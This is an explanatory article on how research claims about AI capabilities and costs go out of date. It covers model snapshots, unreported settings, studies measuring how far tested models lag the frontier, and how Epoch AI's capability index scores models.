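# How Quickly Published Claims About AI Capabilities and Costs Go Out of Date, and How to Keep Current

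## What a claim about AI depends on, and why it expires

Language models are the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers release new models every few weeks or months, withdraw old ones, change prices and rework the products built around them, often without changing the product's name. Researchers, journalists and officials publish claims about what the models can do, what they cost and how they affect their users. Many of these claims are out of date within a year, but some last far longer. The care that went into the test explains part of the difference, and the wording of the claim explains much of the rest.

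Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, illustrates this with the result "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which tends to turn into "Large language models achieve 68%". The original sentence records one test of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in May 2024. If the tester counted correctly, it will still be true in 2040. The reworded sentence is about a group of models that keeps growing. The tester never had evidence about all of them, and each new release could make the sentence false.

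Iacono's 68% is an illustration, but the same thing happens with real studies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The experiment ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 9 February 2026. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), presented the finding as one about language models in general. On their own project page, Bean and colleagues wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". They may be right, but their evidence for "still" comes from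 conversations held in the autumn of 2024.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts in a large collection of papers testing language models state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

### What a result depends on

A capability or cost figure depends on the model snapshot, the configuration, the test, the price list and the date. Summaries routinely drop most of these.

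A model snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The name "GPT-4o" covers more than one snapshot, and "ChatGPT" covers whichever models OpenAI currently offers under that name. OpenAI removed one set of models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March. Developers who reach models through an API, the connection that lets one program call another, often use an alias, a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers examined in the paper publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

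Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. A tester can keep a copy and run exactly the same model years later. A tester who rents the model from a hosting company can be less certain that it is the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

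Configuration means the reasoning effort, tools, prompts, surrounding software and number of attempts the tester used when running the model. In a reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Tools are programs a model can use during a task, such as a web search or a code interpreter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as content filters. People use systems, so a score for the bare model can overstate or understate the performance they get.

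Configuration matters more for some tasks than for others. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested AI agents on programming the weights of language models directly. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5 with reasoning on and 4.1 with it off. The confidence interval for the difference just reached zero, so chance cannot quite be ruled out. Nearly all of the gain came from reading and editing tasks; on tasks that required giving a model a skill, it was under one point. Gringras and Salahshoor cite larger effects in work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where changing the setup moved results on some tasks far more than changing the model version did.

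The test matters just as much. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on equal terms, and a percentage means nothing unless the reader knows which test produced it. Bean and colleagues tested three models on ten medical scenarios. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. When members of the public worked through the same scenarios with those models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. A headline has room for only one of these four figures, though each is a defensible answer to how well language models handle medical problems.

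Cost claims need a price list as well. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, in which a model reads and writes and in which developers usually charge. For a simple request,

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

The price list supplies two of the four terms. The other two depend on the task and the configuration, because the reasoning a model writes in a reasoning mode normally counts as output. KMJournal reported in November 2025 that GPT-4o had a higher input price than its successor GPT-5.1 and the same output price. GPT-5.1 was therefore cheaper for texts of equal length, but it could still have cost more if it reasoned at length before each answer.

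A claim about AI is as old as the test or price list it is based on. Publication can come more than a year later, as it did for Bean and colleagues.

### Four ways a claim can fail

People use "outdated" for several different problems, and each calls for a different response.

Some claims were already wrong when they were made. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI, the developer of Grok, used the documentation of Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Claims that go beyond their evidence are also flawed from the start, though it is harder to judge whether they are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but typical paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with reasoning off and no tools, and is then reported in the news as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The evidence never supported that headline, because stronger models already existed when it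 appeared. The headline could still have been true, since nobody in the example had checked whether models at the frontier, meaning the most capable ones publicly available at the time, would also fail.

A claim can also start out true and become false. In January 2026, it was true that paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and from that day the claim was false for ordinary subscribers. Capability claims also become false, with less warning. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Once GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it was wrong to write that OpenAI's leading model fails two of these problems in three. The size of the improvement is less certain because the two evaluations used different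 prompts and surrounding software.

Other claims remain true but no longer describe the systems in use. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* raised this objection to the Oxford study because participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the paper appeared. These changes don't invalidate the result. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit, which is a fair assessment. The objection is a good reason to limit the claim to the models tested, but it is not evidence that a repeat with newer models would come out differently.

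Finally, a claim can become impossible to check. OpenAI will shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots, along with GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027, after which requests for them through its standard API will fail. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026. The page with that notice lists a six-month minimum for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Researchers will still be able to rerun the Llama 3 part of the Oxford experiment, because Llama 3 is open-weight, but they will have to rely mainly on the existing record for the GPT-4o part.

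Users can see when a model has been withdrawn, but they may not be able to tell when it has changed under the same name. Facchini (2026) ran into both problems in *Auditing a Moving Target*. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in a startup, varying the founder's name and university but not the pitch. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available on the service Facchini had used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated snapshot name, and Facchini sent it byte-identical prompts 5,400 times.

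The pattern of nine measured preferences had shifted (p = 0.005). For instance, the extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain that drop. The evidence that something changed behind the model's name is reasonably good, although no single preference passed the strictest statistical test and the 2025 logs did not store the model name that the server returned. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI altered the model, its filters or the way it served the model.

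### Model age and claim currency

Iacono's remedy for the loose use of "outdated" is to keep two ideas apart. Model age is the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, uses the same subtraction:

model age = publication date − release date of the newest model tested.

For the Oxford study, that comes to about 21 months, counting from GPT-4o's first release. This is longer than usual but not extreme. The median in the 40 papers that Iacono examined was 281 days, or about nine months.

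Claim currency is the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and prices have changed. It can't be calculated from dates alone. Gabashvili cautions that the existence of a successor, a later model from the same developer and product line, does not show that the successor does better on the task in question or that the original finding is no longer valid. In Iacono's comparison, a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative on the system it examined, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can already mislead if its author leaves out the configuration and writes about "AI" in general.

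Days are also a crude measure because two models of the same age can be very different numbers of releases behind their developers' latest. Iacono calls this gap generational distance. System distance is the change in everything around the model, such as search, memory and reasoning effort. Because of these changes, a test of a model can stop resembling the product people use even when the model's name and release date stay the same.

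### Four types of claim

Because whether information is up to date depends on the specific claim, Iacono sorts claims into four types and proposes how sensitive each type is to change. The examples below come from the studies already described.

| Type of claim | Example | Proposed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | GPT-5 solves 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified | High after a major successor or a material change in the test software |
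| Behaviour of a deployed product | Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves GPT-5; OpenAI's own API does not (Abraham and Bucknall) | High when the product, access route or policy changes |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Models favour founders from elite universities (Facchini) | Variable; a pattern may persist while the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | People using a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than people without one (Bean and colleagues) | Often slower, though the model still matters |

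Iacono offers these sensitivities as a reporting aid. Nobody has validated them as expiry dates, and it is unknown whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row. They are a sensible first guess about where to look for outdated claims.

Facchini's experiment gives some support to the third row. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across models from five developers and over thirteen months, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, and its form changed. With DeepSeek's older model, founders from elite universities were only 7 percentage points more likely to win funding, but those who won it received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With the newer model, the gap in the chance of funding grew to 33 points and the gap in money shrank to about €9,000. The claim that language models favour elite graduates in this task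 stayed true throughout, but a figure attached to it would have gone out of date. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias was fading.

One paper usually contains several types of claim, which is why Iacono would update individual claims rather than whole papers. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o's 64.7% for choosing the right level of care is a capability figure, and by December 2026 it is of little use for describing current chatbots. Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's opening message left out information the model needed. This second finding describes a mechanism. It depends a good deal on how patients describe symptoms, which software releases don't change, so it deserves to be taken seriously until someone tests it again. It also depends partly on the model, because a chatbot that asked better questions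 could draw out the missing symptoms. The 2024 conversations can't show whether newer chatbots do so with real patients.

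## Establishing what a study tested and how old it was

To judge whether a finding like Oxford's still applies, a reader needs five facts: the newest model the researchers tested, its release date, the date of the tests, the configuration, and whether the developer has since released a successor. Abstracts seldom give all five. Several research groups have collected these facts from thousands of papers, providing reasonable figures for how old the tested models usually are and some evidence about why.

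### What to look up

A reader can start by finding the newest model the study tested. The methods section or the results tables normally list every model the researchers ran, and models that appear only in the introduction or discussion don't count. Gabashvili's measure of model age uses only the newest model tested. This is sensible for judging how close to the present the evidence reaches, but a single recent model in a table of ten makes the whole paper look recent, even if the main conclusion rests on the other nine.

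The usual obstacle to identifying the model a study tested is that the paper calls it only "ChatGPT". For 1,897 papers that named their main model this way, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could find the real model in the full text of 189 of these papers. The assumed model was weaker than the real one in 119 cases and equally capable in the other 70. Guessing from the date can lead to the opposite error, assuming a newer model than the study used. Of 75 papers whose tests seemed to fall after GPT-4o's release, 46 had used an older model. A reader should therefore search the full text and the supplement, and if neither names a version, write "ChatGPT, version not stated".

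The next step is to find the release date of the snapshot that was tested. A paper on "GPT-4" may have tested the original model of March 2023 or the Turbo version of April 2024, which differ in age by about a year.

The test date is harder to find. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 4,757 full texts for it and found it in 877 (18.4%). The rate was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. They contrast this with Ko and colleagues (2025), who found the date in about half of 159 medical papers in leading journals. When a paper doesn't give the date, a reader can still narrow it down. The tests can't have been run before the model came out. They were nearly always run before the "received" date that many journals print or, for a preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review), before the first version was posted. The exceptions are papers whose authors add a model during revision. In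 11 of the 556 journal articles for which Gabashvili found a received date, the newest model came out after that date.

Papers report the configuration even less often. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) reported whether it was on. For models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had access to any. Far more papers (72%) described their prompts. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. If a paper doesn't mention reasoning, the reader should record the setting as unknown rather than off.

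The last step is to find the successor's release date and compare it with the dates of the tests, the submission and the publication. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o was only three to five months old during the experiment but 21 months old at publication, and GPT-5 came out in between. If GPT-5 had already been available when the tests began, the same 21-month age would have suggested that the researchers chose an outdated model.

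### How old the tested models usually are

Gabashvili's figures are the most recent and run to 28 November 2026. They cover 1,845 publications that compare language models with each other or with a standard such as a benchmark or human performance. Some of the papers came from four earlier systematic reviews and the rest from literature searches. A preprint and the journal article that grew out of it count as two publications. The newest model each paper tested had a median age of 474 days, or nearly 16 months, when the paper was published. For the middle half of the papers, that age was between 284 and 721 days.

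The yearly median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Some of the rise was inevitable, because a model released in late 2022 could not be very old when a 2023 paper was published. The sample also changed, with nearly all the 2024 papers coming from the earlier reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers from the searches. The levelling-off is easier to trust because it also appears in the search results alone, where the median was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

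Papers can fall further behind even when the delay stops growing, because developers keep releasing models. In 2023, 69% of papers that tested a model with an identifiable successor appeared after the successor's release. In 2026, 97% did (690 of 711). The existence of a successor therefore does little to distinguish one new paper from another, and it is more useful to know how long the successor has been out and whether anyone has tried it on the same task. The slowest papers are also getting slower. In the oldest tenth of 2026 papers, the newest model tested was at least 1,295 days old, about three and a half years, compared with 996 days in 2025.

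Gabashvili also reports a separate count by Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), published in the *Journal of Endourology*. Across 5,343 medical publications, the newest model in each was a median of 14.2 months old, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in Gabashvili's own sample also had a median of 14.2 months. The exact match must be partly luck, since the two counts used different samples and definitions, but it makes a large error in either less likely.

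*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) also tracks, by quarter, how old the models in medical papers were at publication. It uses 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Software searched the titles and abstracts for model names and could date the newest model in 5,775 of the records. The mean lag between that model's release and the paper's publication rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

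A rise like this is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If researchers kept testing the same models and developers stopped updating them, the average lag would grow by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they were testing in 2023, while each family aged as it really did. The mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. The trend line rises by 0.753 quarters per quarter in this imaginary case and by 0.329 in the real data, so

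share of the ageing avoided = 1 − (0.329 ÷ 0.753) ≈ 56%.

The score runs from 0% for a research field that never changed models to 100% for one that kept its lag constant. Medical researchers move to newer models at little more than half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing. In a check on the method, papers that named only discontinued model families aged by 1.06 quarters per quarter, very close to the expected 1.

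The direction of the trend is more certain than its size, because abstracts are vague about versions. Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave each family the date of its latest release before the paper appeared. When they assumed the earliest release instead, the lag grew twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter. They also put "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 in one family, which accounts for 2,070 records with a median lag of eight quarters. Some of those papers probably used a newer model, which would make their actual lag shorter.

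Models also seem to be falling out of use in research sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them. A language model separated the 22,504 papers that used one of the models in their methods from those that only mentioned one. Use typically rises after release, peaks and then declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Each later release year is associated with a 23% shorter lifespan and a 27% shorter time to the peak. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

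These are ages at peak use, not the age of a model in a typical paper. The year and a half already includes publication delay, because Trišović counts a paper only when it comes out. The figure for 2023 is the least secure because the data end in 2025, which leaves at most three yearly counts for a model from 2023. Trišović also had to leave out models whose use was still rising. This removes the recent models that are slowest to peak and could exaggerate the trend, although the trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age for including a model. If the trend is real, a delay of 474 days takes up a larger share of the time each new generation of models is used in research.

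### Where the time goes

Gabashvili found that in 77% of 545 journal articles with usable dates, more of the delay between a model's release and the article's publication came before submission than after it, when peer review takes place. The newest model in an article was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication followed a median of 137 days later.

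Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model for 538 of the articles, and 494 of those (92%) were published after the successor's release. In 398 of the 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. If journals had published every manuscript on the day it arrived, the other 96 articles would have appeared before the successor, and the share published after it would have fallen from 92% to 74%. The average difference between the quarter of articles with the oldest models and the quarter with the newest was 719 days, and 606 of those days had built up before submission.

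The 299 days include any wait before the researchers took up the model, as well as ethical approval, data collection, analysis and writing. They also include the months a paper spent at journals that rejected it, so 137 days understates how long peer review took for some papers. Received dates don't show how much of the time each of these took.

Studies with human assessors, such as doctors grading a chatbot's answers, tested somewhat older models than automated studies did. The models' median age at submission or posting was 314.5 days, against 261 for automated studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gabashvili knew the type of assessor for only 278 of 688 publications, so it remains unclear whether studies with human assessors take longer.

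There is a hint from preprints that the choice of model matters. The newest models they tested were a median of 218 days old at posting, younger than those in journal manuscripts at submission. Adjusted for the year and for how Gabashvili found the papers, the difference was 109 days (95% confidence interval 66 to 152). Peer review can't explain this difference directly, because it had not begun when the manuscripts were submitted. However, the preprints and the articles were different papers by different people, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also accounted for which model each paper tested.

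Bin Tareaf and colleagues make the strongest claim about choice of model. They conclude that randomised trials, the studies medicine relies on most, lag because of the models they evaluate, and that the length of the research matters little. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Sixty-two percent of trials tested a model family with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. When the researchers looked only at papers on families still in development, the trials' disadvantage shrank to 0.02 quarters, or about two days.

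The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The comparison rests on only 22 trials, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge. More seriously, their measure of lag depends only on the model family and the quarter of publication. A trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 and a preprint that tried the latest GPT-4 last month receive the same lag if they are published in the same quarter, so the measure can't distinguish slow trials from fast ones when the family is still in development. Families are also classed as "discontinued" in hindsight. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023 was using a family still in development, since OpenAI had released a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that June, but the family may have become obsolete before the trial ended.

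So trials lag mainly because so many tested model families that developers later abandoned, but the data can't show how often investigators could have chosen a better model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose remedies that would help whether or not a better model had been available. Investigators could commit to the newest model available when they register the trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model along the way.

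Trials were also the least likely of the empirical designs to identify their model precisely. Half gave a version, an access date or a similar detail, against 83% of studies that compare models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial's methods section may well name the version, so they go too far in inferring that half of the randomised evidence can't be attributed to a definite model version.

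Cost probably contributes to the delay too. Gringras and Salahshoor say that testing a frontier model at high reasoning effort costs 10 to 100 times as much per token as testing a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same developer. Nobody has measured how much of the delay this explains.

### How far behind the frontier

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus was clearly the more capable. Release dates miss such differences, so Gringras and Salahshoor measure distance in capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

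ECI gap = score of the best publicly available model on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested.

The two researchers published their analysis plan, which focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, in advance. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that test a named language model on an applied task. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and the researchers coded a sample by hand to check it. They could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers.

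The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model. The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so the models in published papers improved at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but unevenly. The median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. In 2023 many researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the frontier model, and those two models are 12.63 points apart. By 2024 GPT-4 had become the most common choice. Because the growth was so uneven, the average is a poor basis for projecting the gap into 2027.

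Both figures also depend on assumed test dates. Most papers don't say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because the frontier was lower then.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year (ECI points) |
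|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main estimate) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that stated their test date and whose model had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who record the date may be more careful and may choose newer models, so this figure may not hold for the other papers. But 180 days from testing to publication looks short for a journal article. Gabashvili's median of 137 days between submission and publication would leave about six weeks for analysis, writing and any earlier rejections. The main estimate is therefore probably too high for journal articles. It may be too low for preprints, which can appear within weeks of the tests. The gap is above zero and grows under every assumption, but the estimate of about 10 points is much less certain than its narrow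 confidence interval (10.31 to 10.45) implies.

These figures come from the September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*. The May version gave a median of 10.85 points, growth of 5.53 points a year, and an estimate that the time taken by peer review would explain about a quarter of the gap. In September, Gringras and Salahshoor lowered both figures and dropped the estimate, reasoning that comparing different assumed dates can't isolate the effect of peer review. Because the results changed between versions, citations of the audit should specify which one they use.

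### Older models, cheaper models and unreported settings

A paper's results can lag behind the frontier because its model is old, because the researchers used a cheaper model when a stronger one was available, or because they ran a good model in a weak configuration. It helps to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ.

Papers often test old models. In the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the best model a paper tested was most often GPT-4o. Among the 12,643 papers from 2025 and early 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor count 995 in which the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of those name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", and some must have used a later model.

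To study cheaper models, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested one model when a stronger model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of it, as with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They found 4,014 papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points between the two models on a capability index. The difference has to be positive because they selected papers for which a stronger model existed. Its size also depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes these papers and lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero. Researchers do test weaker models when stronger ones are available, but it is unclear how much weaker those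 models are.

The effect of unreported settings is even harder to quantify. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example based on SWE-bench Verified in which nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The other six are estimates from related experiments. The example makes it plausible that several small handicaps add up to a large one, but a reader can't use it to correct the score in a particular paper.

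Missing details are most harmful when the conclusion doesn't name the model at all. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. This estimate combines the software's labels for 18,565 papers with a correction based on 231 papers that the two researchers coded by hand. If one coder's labels were the standard, the estimate would be 50.2%, and with the other's it would be 58.6%. The odds of such a conclusion rise by about 23% with each publication year, and in the hand-coded papers the share rose from 42% for 2022–2024 to 60% for 2025–2026.

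Some of these general conclusions have better support than others. A paper that tested ten frontier models can support a broad claim that a paper on one small model can't, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. A reader can tell them apart by restating each conclusion in terms of the models tested. "Language models struggle with legal reasoning" may become "Most of the leading models of spring 2026 struggled with legal reasoning" or "A free chatbot struggled with legal reasoning in 2024."

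### Whether an old result is a wrong one

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models were behind the frontier, and they warn against reading these delays as a measure of how much of the research is wrong. They didn't rerun any of the experiments. A gap of 10 points on a general index doesn't show how a newer model would do at a specific task, such as reading a particular kind of scan.

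They did test one form of the suspicion that outdated models were behind the pessimistic findings. If it were right, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. Across 12,660 papers, after adjusting for field, year and journal, the negative papers had tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier. The confidence interval runs from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further, so there is no clear difference.

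Some subsets do show a difference, but its direction varies. Negative papers were further behind by 0.76 points in 2024 and by 0.90 points among journal articles, but closer by 0.89 points from 2025 onwards and by 1.72 points among preprints. Gringras and Salahshoor ran fourteen such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so a few differences would be expected by chance. All four are small compared with the typical gap of several points.

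This is good evidence against the idea that AI's critics as a group rely on older models than its enthusiasts do, but weak evidence about what repeating the negative studies with newer models would show. The papers ask different questions, and researchers with access to the best models may well set them harder tasks, which would hide any effect of a model's age. The software also judged the tone of conclusions less reliably than the plan required, and such errors tend to make real differences look smaller.

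Reported failures also go out of date more easily than reported successes. If a model passed a sound test in 2024, later releases can't change the fact that some model can pass it. But a failure may no longer hold once the model's successor comes out, which has nearly always happened by the time the paper is published.

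## Placing a model on a capability index

Whether a reported failure still occurs depends partly on how far models have advanced since the test. A capability index gives a rough measure of that advance because it puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI for their gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created this index by combining results from 41 benchmarks.

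A reader can work out the same gap for a single study. GPT-4o has the highest score of the models in the Oxford study, at 128.8 in Epoch AI's list of 1 September 2026. The first three rows below come from that list. The last row uses the record score of 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Frontier model | ECI | GPT-4o's gap |
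|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2024, tests begin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| 14 October 2024, tests end | o1-mini | 136.6 | 7.8 |
| 9 February 2026, publication | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 27.4 |
| 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 45 |

Readers can use the gap on the test date to judge whether the researchers picked a strong model. Bean and colleagues did, since a gap of 1.2 points is small compared with the 90% interval for GPT-4o, which runs from 124.2 to 130.7. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out while the tests were under way. Today's gap shows how poorly GPT-4o represents the best models now available. It is 45 points, more than twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

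### How Epoch AI calculates a score

Raw benchmark scores are hard to compare, since 30% on a difficult test can be a better result than 60% on an easy one. ECI deals with this by borrowing from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that three numbers determine the score a model should get on a benchmark: the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and the benchmark's slope *α*. The formula is

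expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The three middle rows of the table come from Epoch AI, and the outer two were calculated using the formula and the same rounded slopes.

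| Model's ECI | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 128.8 (GPT-4o) | 21% | 3% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | over 99% |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of points a model needs to climb from 20% to 80%:

points needed = 2 × ln 4 ÷ α ≈ 2.77 ÷ α.

That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, separates models near its own difficulty very well but soon stops distinguishing stronger ones. WeirdML separates neighbouring models less sharply but stays useful over a much wider range.

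Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that would reproduce a large, incomplete table of scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the results on one scale. If one model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is, so a model tested only on the first can be compared with a model tested only on the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded that research and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

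Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. As Ho and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the index scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and places everything else relative to them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

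Ho and colleagues looked for the single best-fitting set of values. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each number. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare AI models directly. An AI model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two anchors have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their positions.

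To enter the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores that fall between 10% and 90% after the benchmarks are adjusted to a common range. Scores near 0% or 100% show only that a test was far too hard or too easy. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps its extreme scores too, but replaces exact scores of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9% because the Bayesian model can't handle them.

The value substituted for a 100% score may matter. With ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above. The fit draws on many benchmarks at once, so no model's index score would move by the full 11 points, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice does affect the index. Frontier models are the most sensitive to it because they have the most scores near 100%.

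### How fast the frontier moves

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this pace on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI calculated each rate by fitting a straight line to only the models that took the lead on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

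The line for reasoning models, extended to 12 November, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. Progress may have sped up, or this release may be unusually strong. The September scores also appear to predate the Bayesian method, so the new calculation could explain part of the difference between the model's score and the line. The 45-point gap for GPT-4o could be off by a few points for the same reason.

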